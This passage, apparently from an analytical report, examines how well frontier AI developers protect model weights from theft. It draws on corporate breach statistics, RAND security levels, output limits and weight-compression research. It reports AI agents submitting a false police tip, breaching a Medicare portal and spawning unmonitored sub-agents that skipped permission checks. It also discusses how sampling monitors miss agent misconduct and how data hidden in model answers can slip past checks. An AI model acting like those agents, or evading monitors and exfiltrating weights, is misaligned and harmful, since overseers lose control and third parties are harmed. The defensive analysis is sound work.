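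In July another Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called unacceptable. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

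| Case | Delay | End of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in a test, April 2026 | About three months | Anthropic found it |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Two months | Anthropic had found and reported it |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare, June 2026 | About three months | The government learned of it |

These delays are not dwell times, so they can't be compared with Mandiant's 14 days. The developer had started the agent itself, so its network had no intruder to find, and the damage took place on systems it does not monitor. The Medicare delay also runs until the victim was told of the breach, and OpenAI may have detected it well before then.

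A developer also uses different tools to monitor its weights than to review its agents. Anthropic has AI models read samples of its internal AI traffic. According to rud.is, these models read some kinds of traffic in full, but only 0.2% of the internal traffic in which the incidents happened. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, it has only an 18% chance of seeing any of 100 exchanges in which an agent misbehaves. Sampling at this rate is a poor way to catch rare events, but the rate doesn't show how closely Anthropic monitors the servers that store its weights.

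The delays could be longer or shorter than the time a theft would go undetected. A thief would try harder to hide than most of these agents did, but copying terabytes of weights might set off alarms that filling in a form on a police website would not. The useful lesson is only that Anthropic had records of its agents' actions but did not examine them until something outside the company prompted it to.

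Two other incidents in the August report are more relevant to weights because they concern controls inside Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters against help with biological weapons were switched off for about 50,000 people who rated the models' answers for outside suppliers, while Anthropic believed the filters were working. The setting that switched them off also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the document. A control on weights could also be missing on one route without Anthropic knowing, and an outsider reading the list of ten could not tell.

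In the other incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's AI monitoring covered none of them. Staff noticed when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although its monitoring still misses some use of sensitive clusters. If the agent had copied files instead, no missing jobs would have alerted staff. Other security tools might have caught the copying, but the incident doesn't show whether they would have.

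### Figures that no developer publishes

No frontier developer publishes its dwell time, its patch delay, or how often intruders have returned after removal, though all three rates are available for ordinary organisations. Developers also don't publish how many people can copy the weights, or what share of their machines are updated by the deadline.

In a non-binding plan from October 2024, still on its website, Anthropic proposed automatic updates and blocking devices that fall behind on critical ones. The plan gives no deadline in days for patching, so it can't be compared with RAND's limits or Verizon's median. It also includes fake weights to bait intruders and mock attacks that simulate insiders and compromised suppliers. Anthropic has not published the results of the mock attacks.

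Anthropic does publish some results of a different kind of mock attack. In October 2026 it tested whether an automated system could get past its biological-weapons filters as well as human experts could. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans had weeks or months. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to rud.is. Neither exercise tested whether somebody could steal the weights, but both are evidence that a developer can report on its own weaknesses without showing attackers how to exploit them.

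AI developers have good reason to keep some security details secret. Knowing that a developer takes 40 days to patch its gateways would help a thief, and knowing which gateways would help even more. A year-old figure for the whole company would help a thief much less, and it would let outsiders check whether a well-funded AI developer does any better than the average firm. That is the most useful comparison, and nobody can currently make it.

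Better reporting rules would also make the absence of reported thefts more informative. In its proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) classes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If developers had to report every such incident, a year without reports would mean that they knew of no theft, though undetected thefts would still go unreported.

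### The audits due at the end of 2026

Some of this may change soon. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

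The auditors are due a month before the standards, so the first of them may start work without agreed criteria. Examining a developer's networks would then take months. How useful the examination is for judging the security of weights would depend on whether the auditors look at weights and how much of what they find becomes public.

Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its own main procedures, leaving out "substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic has a rule requiring a second employee's approval without looking for an old server on which the rule had never taken effect.

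A more useful audit would measure results on the systems with access to model weights. Auditors could check how many of these systems had missed their update deadline and how long the developer took to notice a hired attacker. They could publish combined figures for all six companies, as Verizon combines its contributors' cases without identifying the victims. Outsiders would still not know which developer was weakest, but they would have the first measurements of patch delay and detection time at companies of this kind.

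## What the rates imply for a theft of weights

Until AI developers publish such measurements, the rates of ordinary companies allow some rough calculations about a theft. The calculations here assume a weights file of 1 TB (a trillion bytes), about two-thirds the size of Kimi K3's. The file size, connection speeds, failure rates and numbers of attempts are all illustrative assumptions.

### How long the copying takes

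A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time to copy it depends only on the speed of the connection. The longer periods in the table are dwell times from Mandiant's own investigations, which leave out intruders nobody caught.

| Illustrative pace | Speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Fast copy | 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| Slower copy | 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| Spread over the median dwell time for all intrusions | 6.6 Mbit/s | 14 days |
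| Spread over the median for espionage | 0.76 Mbit/s | 122 days |
| Spread over the average BRICKSTORM intrusion | 0.24 Mbit/s | 393 days |

None of these speeds is demanding. The slowest is slower than a typical video call. If Lapsus$ told the truth about taking 1 TB from Nvidia in about a week, it averaged 13 Mbit/s.

If we assume for illustration that the developer has the same chance of detecting an intruder every day, and the median dwell time is *m* days, the chance of staying unnoticed for *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/*m*). A thief who needed 9.3 days to copy the weights would finish unnoticed 63% of the time if the median were 14 days, and 95% of the time if it were 122 days.

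Those percentages apply to an intruder who has already found the weights. In the hypothetical VPN gateway case, the intruder spent 28 days inside the network before copying anything. With those days included, the chance of finishing unnoticed falls to 16% at the 14-day median, but only to 81% at the 122-day median.

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection probably makes long stays look rarer than they are. Companies tend to catch careless intruders early, so those who remain after a few months are mostly careful, and the daily chance of catching them is lower.

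Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) also use a constant daily chance of detection in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, but they set it at 0.1%. That implies a median dwell time of 693 days, far longer than Mandiant's figure for espionage. They call this value highly situational and expect attackers to adjust their activity to stay hidden. The two Mandiant medians imply daily chances of 4.8% and 0.57%, so the plausible range is very wide.

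Brown and colleagues' main finding is that a thief may not have to move the whole file. A company that serves a model to customers needs weights that run quickly, which limits how far it can compress them. A thief can compress them much further and recover the lost performance later with more training. The paper reports compression of 16 to 100 times, enough to cut the time a theft takes from months to days in its scenarios.

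The evidence is best for the lower end of that range. At about sixteenfold compression, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at roughly tenfold compression, although it was retrained on only a twentieth as much data. The evidence for the upper end is mostly measurements of how closely compressed weights matched the originals, without full tests of the resulting models. The ratios are relative to sixteen-bit weights, so sixteenfold compression would make a four-bit file like Kimi K3's only four times smaller. That would still cut the 9.3-day copy to 2.3 days.

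### Why copying may give the thief away

The 63% and 95% figures rest on the assumption that a day of copying is no riskier for the thief than any other day, which is probably wrong. An intruder who reads email can look like an employee, but a sudden transfer of hundreds of gigabytes from a server to an unfamiliar address stands out from the server's normal traffic. Simply measuring the volume of outgoing data can reveal the transfer, even if the thief has encrypted the files.

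Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores this effect. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues base their defence on it in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They expect large, fast transfers to be easier to detect, while a leak that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth much.

Even a modest alarm would greatly reduce the thief's chance of success. Suppose that each day of copying carries a 10% chance of an alarm that leads staff to stop the transfer, on top of the chance of detection implied by the 122-day median. The thief's chance of completing the 9.3-day copy then falls from 95% to 36%. If the alarm has a 30% chance each day, it falls to 3.5%. Dwell-time statistics contain almost no information about such an alarm, because few of the intrusions they cover involved moving a terabyte.

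Copying more slowly does not necessarily help the thief. If the daily chance of an alarm is proportional to the copying speed, a thief who halves the speed faces half the daily risk for twice as many days. The total risk from the alarm stays about the same, and the developer has longer to notice the intruder in other ways. Slower copying is safer for the thief if the alarm sounds only above a set speed, as many simple alarms do.

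Someone also has to respond to the alarm in time. In 2023 Microsoft took nine days from the first warning to cancel the key that Storm-0558 had stolen. If a developer took nine days to respond to an alarm on the first day of copying, a thief copying at 10 Mbit/s would already have 97% of the terabyte. At 100 Mbit/s, a response the next day would be too late. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls many servers could take a small part of the weights from each and finish before anyone can intervene.

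### What output limits would change

A limit on outgoing data lets the developer, rather than the thief, set the maximum speed at which weights can leave the network. Anthropic lists such limits among its controls but does not publish the permitted rate. RAND gives example figures in its checklists.

RAND suggests a limit of 400 KB an hour for a server where researchers can run their own code on the weights. At that rate, copying 1 TB would take about 285 years. RAND also assumes that a tenth of the file could be enough, to allow for lower-precision or partial copies, and copying that much would take about 28 years.

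| RAND's example limit | Level | Time for 1 TB | Time for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour from a research server | SL3 | 285 years | 28 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts, if a thief controls all of them | SL3 | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights' size a year, across all connections | SL4 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB a month from an isolated network | SL5 | 20 months | 2 months |

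RAND's text contains a small error. It equates 400 KB an hour with about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second. At 100 bits per second, a full copy would take more than 2,500 years. The difference hardly matters for security, but a developer that used the wrong figure would set its researchers' limit about nine times lower than necessary.

The monthly quota is a bigger problem. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% of the weights' size per year, or under 10 GB for this model. One researcher's quota allows 12 GB a year, and 50 researchers' quotas allow 600 GB, or 60% of the file. Taking over 50 accounts one by one would be hard, but a single flaw in the login system might open all of them.

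RAND wants removals from the isolated network at SL5 to be rare, and much of the protection comes from requiring several people to review and approve each one. The SL5 limit itself looks strangely loose next to the SL4 limit, because it allows the same monthly total as the 50 quotas.

Whether a limit is tight enough depends on how long intruders stay unnoticed. The next table uses the same constant daily chance of detection as before and ignores any alarm the copying itself might set off.

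| Copying time | Unnoticed at a 14-day median | Unnoticed at a 122-day median | Unnoticed at a 393-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 days | 63% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 months | 5% | 71% | 86% |
| 200 days | Under 0.1% | 32% | 60% |
| 2 years | Under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |
| 28 years | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A limit that delays a thief by two months would stop most intruders whom companies catch as quickly as the average criminal, but fewer than a third of spies. Even a two-year delay would fail about one time in six against an intruder as well hidden as the BRICKSTORM group. The 400 KB limit is low enough to work even if the developer were very bad at detecting intruders.

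### Servers that have to answer customers

Such low limits are possible only where little data needs to leave. The developer cannot set the limit on a server that answers customers below the traffic needed to send those answers. In *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. At that rate, a limit equal to normal traffic would delay a thief by only about a day.

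One reader of the post objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed. A thief who wanted to stay hidden would have to leave most of the traffic alone, so the real delay would be longer. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, makes a similar point about thieves who hide stolen data inside real answers. Customers might notice if those answers became strange or worse.

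Greenblatt also proposed compressing the answers before they leave the protected servers, which would let the developer lower the limit. Text compresses better than weights do. In Rinberg's tests on real chatbot conversations, the text shrank to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, and lowering the limit to match would extend the one-day delay to about ten days. A more extreme method has a small public model ask the protected model yes-or-no questions, so that only the answers have to leave the servers. It works on some problems, but Rinberg considers it not ready for production.

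Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers as well. A language model picks each word partly at random, but a computer can reproduce the choice if it has the same starting number, called a seed. A second, trusted server can therefore repeat a request and compare the results. Data hidden in an answer changes some of its words. Small numerical differences between machines also change a few words, which leaves a thief some room to hide data. For a 1 TB model with that much traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the checks would extend the minimum time for a hidden theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

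*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to combine weak evidence from many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. In tests on four models, it took a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch attackers who did not know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid very little in each answer escaped detection for all 250 answers in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can limit leaks through answers but not stop them. The remaining leak may be too slow for a large weights file but still fast enough for a password or an encryption key.

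A delay of 200 days would be much better than one day. But at the espionage median, a thief would still have a 32% chance of going unnoticed for that long, unless the checks or something else raised an alarm.

RAND's experts had what the study calls a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt it. Each view is defensible for some machines. A research server can have a limit so low that stealing the weights through it would take decades, provided the researchers can do without large outputs. A limit alone might delay a thief by a day on a server that customers use.

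Greenblatt's estimates fell between the two camps. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply stop a thief who did not also defeat the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that serious work on them would produce a useful defence. He also stressed that he was not a security expert. His most hopeful scenario, in which all the answers a model ever produces take up less space than its weights, now looks unrealistic for a popular model. At 1 TB a day, a year of answers would be 365 times the size of the weights file, and tenfold compression would still leave them more than 36 times as large. The scenario remains realistic for a model that the developer uses only internally and whose outputs mostly stay in the same building.

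### Many attempts at a small chance

A single thief may be unlikely to succeed, but a valuable model will probably attract more than one attempt. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose four states each try once a year for five years, making 20 attempts. The chance of at least one theft is 64% if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and 18% if each has a 1% chance. To keep the total below 10%, the developer would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 0.5%.

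An intruder who returns after removal counts as another attempt, so reinfection raises *n*. Slow patching raises *p*, mostly for attackers who rely on old flaws.

The 64% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer has a weakness every attacker can use, and that nobody can get in without it. Each attempt would still have a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would also be 5%, because they would all succeed or all fail. Real attempts fall between these two cases. Attackers try different routes, and new weaknesses appear as the developer's systems change over five years, but the developer can also learn from the attempts it detects. The total chance is therefore probably below 64% but well above 5%.

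### Layers that fail together

RAND requires two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It defines independent layers as ones "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined", but it gives no failure rate for any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer fails in 30% of attacks on it, and that a shared cause defeats every layer at once in 2% of attacks.

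| Layers | All fail, if fully independent | All fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9% | 10.8% |
| Four | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Eight | 0.007% | 2.0% |

When the layers share a cause of failure, going from four layers to eight lowers the risk by less than a third. A developer with four layers would reduce the risk more by halving the probability of the shared cause to 1%, which would bring the total risk to 1.8%.

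Mandiant describes several shared causes of security failure in ordinary companies. Many companies connect the software that manages their virtual machines to the same directory of accounts that staff use to log in. An attacker who steals one administrator's identity can then encrypt everything, so Mandiant advises cutting that connection. Cloning a virtual machine from outside, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, bypasses both its login controls and its monitoring software. A company might have counted those as two layers.

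A single cause can also make several safeguards fail at once at AI developers. According to rud.is, one setting at Anthropic disabled both the biological-weapons filters and their log.

Shared causes of failure become more serious over many attempts. If eight layers failed independently, 20 attempts would have a 0.13% chance of at least one success. If each attempt also had a separate 2% chance that a shared cause would defeat all eight layers, the chance of at least one success would rise to 33%.

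### The most important input and the missing ones

For a theft over the network, the most important input is the speed at which data can leave. 100 Mbit/s is more than 100,000 times faster than 400 KB an hour, while Mandiant's dwell times differ by a factor of 28. The developer can also set this speed, provided the limit covers every machine with a copy of the weights, but the limit does nothing against an employee who carries out a drive.

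No public data exist on how often an alarm stops a bulk copy in time. A developer could measure this fairly easily by sending a dummy file the size of the weights out of the network and seeing whether anyone reacts in time. RAND's SL4 checklist already includes regular attempts, by both software and people, to get data out of the protected systems.

The rate of shared failures is also unknown, and much harder to measure. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately, which can show how often single layers fail but not how often they all fail together. Testers would have to attack the whole system to measure that, and even 148 failed attacks in a row would not quite rule out a 2% rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

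## Whether corporate averages predict the security of AI developers

The calculations about a theft borrowed their detection rates from ordinary companies. A pessimist could defend that, and draw a wider conclusion, with an argument like this:

1. Ordinary organisations often fail at basic security tasks, such as installing patches and noticing intruders.
2. AI developers resemble ordinary organisations in the ways that cause those failures.
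3. The attackers who want model weights are at least as capable as those in the corporate statistics.
4. One success is enough, because nobody can take stolen weights back.
5. Corporate practice will therefore not bring an AI developer to SL4 or SL5.

The conclusion could mean that a developer will fall short of SL4 if it does only what the average company does. Few specialists would dispute that, because the SL4 checklist consists largely of measures that hardly any company has. Relying mainly on interviews, RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would take investment "well beyond" the industry's default course. But the conclusion could also mean that an AI developer will fall short whatever it tries, because companies in general do. This stronger claim depends on the corporate averages, which are weak evidence for it.

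### How often ordinary organisations fail

There is strong evidence that corporate security often fails. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, the SL1 deadline, and 40% had adopted two-factor login. Most British businesses are tiny, so the survey probably understates how secure larger companies are.

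Verizon's and Qualys's figures cover only KEV flaws, which attackers are known to have used, so the failures they record matter even if most unfixed flaws don't. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports an analysis by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, which found that only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were either in the KEV catalog or had more than a 10% estimated chance of exploitation. FIRST also found that the number of flaws a company needs to fix had stayed almost flat, even though total disclosures had jumped. This is a good reason to ignore raw counts of flaws.

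A company can also fail while looking competent. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used to build web applications. According to Murphy and Stone, its staff finished patching within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Chinese state hackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice. The hackers copied records on roughly 148 million Americans. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, one of which had recommended automatic patching and a better inventory years earlier. Outsiders who read an AI developer's list of controls today know about as much about its security as they could have known about Equifax's.

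### Where AI developers resemble ordinary companies

Murphy and Stone divide organisations into "leading-edge" and "trailing-edge". Leading-edge organisations take the risk of attack seriously and have the money and skill to change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, have too few security staff and patch slowly. Only a small percentage of companies are leading-edge, so an average over thousands of organisations mostly reflects trailing-edge ones.

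How well corporate averages predict the security of AI developers depends on whether the developers share the causes of corporate failures. AI developers look leading-edge because they can hire specialists and most of their systems are only a few years old, but they may still share those causes. The following comparison is a judgement, based partly on the reasons Qualys gives for slow patching.

| Cause of slow patching | At an AI developer |
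|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | Much weaker |
| Old systems | Weaker |
| Unclear ownership of machines | Possibly stronger, because fast growth keeps adding machines, teams and suppliers |
| Machines too critical to interrupt | About as strong, because customers expect constant service and stopping a training run is expensive |

Developers also have many researchers who want to work with the weights, and they run a lot of third-party software. Money can reduce the security risks from both but not remove them, because a developer can't patch a supplier's product before the supplier releases a fix, and it can't greatly restrict researchers' access to the weights without slowing their work.

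The best argument against judging AI developers by corporate averages is that those averages cover whole networks, while a developer has only a few files to protect. Suppose a developer has 10,000 machines, of which 50 can reach the weights, and the other 9,950 have fixes for 91% of their known flaws. If the 50 have fixes for 99.9% of theirs, the company's average is 91.0%. If they have fixes for only half, it is 90.8%. So even a developer's own average is almost useless for judging the machines that matter most, and an average from other companies is less useful still. To show that the 50 machines are well protected, optimists would still need evidence about those machines, and developers haven't published any.

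### Companies that patch early

If the average company is a poor match for AI developers, a better one might be the minority that patch a flaw before CISA adds it to the KEV catalog. Abbasi reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances that early in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But these early fixes fell from 16.6% of all instances to 12.1%, because the total grew faster.

An AI developer that patched this way would probably meet the SL2 deadlines and might meet the SL3 deadlines, but it would still be exposed to zero-days. The 12.1% is a share of fixes, not of companies. Even a careless company contributes to it if its browsers update automatically, so the figure doesn't show how well the best companies patch all their machines.

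### Large cloud companies

Google, Microsoft and Amazon resemble AI developers more than the average company does. They have money, expert staff, public services that run constantly and assets that states want. Murphy and Stone count such companies as leading-edge but note that they are not infallible, citing the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's customers.

This reference class is hard to use because its members differ so much. Between 2020 and early 2024, Microsoft suffered at least five serious intrusions that became public: one by Lapsus$ and two each by Storm-0558 and Russia's SVR. No comparable break-in at Google has become public since 2009. Microsoft may attract more attacks because so many governments use its email. Even so, estimates based on this class range from about one serious public intrusion a year to fewer than one a decade.

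An outsider would need to know whether a given developer is more like Google or more like Microsoft. Google DeepMind has the advantage of being able to use Google's infrastructure. For the others, the answer depends on private details such as how they manage keys and old accounts.

### Intelligence agencies that lost their hacking tools

Intelligence agencies are a test case for what stricter rules can achieve, because they vet their staff, isolate their networks and have legal powers that no company has. Their hacking tools are also a good analogy for model weights, because both are secret files that a thief can copy and use.

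In spring 2016 a CIA employee stole a large collection of hacking tools and documents. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* put the amount between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 189 times the lower one, so the agency had little idea how much it had lost. Even 180 gigabytes is more than a tenth of the size of Kimi K3's published files, and RAND advises treating a tenth as useful to a thief. The agency discovered the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks published the material, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*.

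The failures were basic. The unit had not separated its most sensitive tools from one another, staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit did not monitor what users did on systems with sensitive data, Threatpost reported. The task force blamed the unit for putting cyber weapons development ahead of its own security, and wrote that daily security practice had become "woefully lax", according to passages quoted in The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*. An AI developer racing to train its next model has a similar temptation to put development ahead of security.

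The NSA had a strong reason to improve its security after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret documents in 2013. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps* (2016) examined seven of the agency's measures for controlling privileged access and found that three had not been effectively implemented. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* reports that the agency had not consistently locked racks of servers holding highly classified data or meaningfully cut the number of privileged users. Government Executive (2017) reported that it also lacked a detailed plan for finishing the work.

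A later news report, shared on the Interesting People mailing list, describes an audit by the NSA's inspector general that again found many breaches of internal rules. The agency had still not completed its plans to require more than one person for access to data centres, and staff were not scanning portable drives for viruses. RAND's checklist for weights calls for approval by several people at SL3 and above, so an AI developer would have to do something the NSA found difficult.

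The NSA also lost hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had known about for years. After outside hackers leaked it, others used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone. Companies were safe if they had promptly installed a patch that Microsoft released about two months before the attack, after a warning from the NSA, but no patch could protect against a stolen AI model.

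The news report on the mailing list counts at least four catastrophic breaches at the NSA in under a decade. If breaches happened at random at a rate of 0.4 a year, the chance of at least one in five years would be 86%. The chance of losing one particular file would be lower, because the NSA has a huge workforce and a vast number of secrets. By contrast, a developer could limit direct access to its weights to 20 people.

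The thefts from the two agencies show that wealth, expertise and strict rules are not enough to get a complete SL5 system built and maintained, which is a reason not to trust a list of controls by itself. Neither agency had fully put its protections in place, so the thefts are not evidence that a complete system would fail.

| Reference class | What it predicts for an AI developer | Main weakness |
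|---|---|---|
| Average organisations | Some machines stay open for months, and even SL1 patching deadlines slip | Most have less money and less reason to worry |
| Companies that patch early | Good protection against old flaws, little against zero-days | The figure counts fixes, not companies |
| Large cloud companies | Good protection against most criminals, occasional losses to states | Google and Microsoft have very different records |
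| Intelligence agencies | Strict rules, uneven practice and occasional large losses to insiders | They have far more staff and secrets to manage |

Large cloud companies seem the best guide to how well a developer would resist outside intruders, and intelligence agencies the best guide to how well it would resist insiders. The average organisation is a guide mainly to the security of the developer's neglected machines. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for predicting security against criminals, but less for states, because none of the four classes has a record of reliably keeping states out.

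### Attackers who want one particular target

AI developers clearly attract capable attackers, and the difference in motivation between these attackers and those who target ordinary companies may matter even more than the difference in skill. Murphy and Stone argue that many poorly defended companies have escaped damage simply because nobody had enough reason to attack them. A frontier AI developer can't expect to be overlooked in the same way.

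The share of ordinary companies that suffer a breach would understate the risk to an AI developer that has the same defences but attracts more attacks. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a company that faces one every five years has about a 2% chance of a break-in each year, while a developer that faces ten a year has about a 65% chance.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that the victim was too slow to patch, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Patching statistics are therefore more relevant to state attacks than they would be if states relied only on zero-days.

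An attacker needs only one completed theft, but a break-in is just the first step. The intruder still has to find the weights, gain access to them and copy them out, and the defender can stop the theft at any step. If the theft takes six steps, and each has an independent 20% chance of setting off an alarm that staff act on in time, the intruder completes all six only 26% of the time. The corporate rates mostly measure the first step and the overall time to detection, so they provide very little information about the steps closest to the weights.

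### Attackers with AI

Most of the corporate figures describe 2025, and attackers' tools have improved a lot since then. Atkinson, who oversees security at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that all historical data on flaws and losses come from a time when finding flaws was slow and expensive. If attackers can now find more flaws by paying for more computing, those data may be a poor guide to future losses.

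*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the British government institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for models to find, and experts had reviewed its design for security.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models did original security research, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its test networks before.

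The conditions of the test, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in detail, affect what the result implies for a real company:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Members of the public would get less help from the same models |
| No security team was watching or responding | Easier than a defended network, and no evidence about detection |
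| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems, though no passwords | Easier, since they began almost like an intruder already inside |
| The network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder, since they could not fetch tools or information |

Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. That rate may not hold for other networks, because all 12 runs were against the same one. The institute considers the result a lower bound on the models' abilities and has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

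Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. On tests of evading detection, it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The model's failure against hardened targets is compatible with the Zero Energy result if those targets were better defended than Zero Energy. An AI developer would want the servers storing its weights to resemble the hardened targets, but its other machines probably don't.

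The cost of the test runs also calls RAND's classes of attacker into question. An amateur with a budget of $1,000 could pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the experts in the 2024 study gave amateurs less than a 20% chance of success with zero-days. But an amateur can't simply buy what the institute tested, because OpenAI restricts the more permissive version to approved users and monitors it. The experts' scores for weak attackers now look too low, but the test doesn't show by how much.

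OpenAI had already decided that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute agrees that the models can do this. Such an attack is closer to the work of a well-funded team than to an amateur's, though a crime syndicate or a state also has people who can bribe staff or enter buildings.

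When attackers use AI, the three corporate rates change in meaning as well as size. A patch delay of 43 days becomes more dangerous if attackers need hours instead of weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. Dwell time could fall because attackers finish sooner rather than because defenders improved. If a network's chance of detecting an intruder were the same every hour and its median dwell time were 14 days, an intruder who needed 15.4 hours would have a 3% chance of being detected before finishing.

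So far, the real chance of noticing such an attacker is probably higher. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September 2026. The attackers use automated hacking tools, often with cheap open models. These tools are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may not be. The NCSC has found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit, and believes good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

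The rise began too recently for the corporate statistics published in 2026 to reflect it. The next Mandiant and Verizon reports should be the first to include some of these attacks.

An attacker using AI may find the weights in hours but can't transfer them faster than the connection allows. A limit on outgoing data therefore remains useful against such an attacker, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the limit itself.

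### Defenders with AI

AI also helps defenders find flaws. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, and major suppliers now fix hundreds in a single update, according to the head of the NCSC in Martin's report. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and stop them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fortune reported that Hugging Face had contained the attack by the time OpenAI made contact.

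A flaw still has to be patched after it is found. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated systems, the entrants found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Atkinson notes that 11 of them were patched. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses AI to find flaws in important software, had a much larger backlog. Its first report said that under 1% of the flaws had been patched. It was published in May 2026, soon after the project began, so the share has probably risen since.

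Each patch a supplier releases also gives its customers more work, and AI lets attackers use the patch to find the flaw it fixes more quickly. The software an AI developer uses could therefore become safer while the developer's backlog of uninstalled patches grows.

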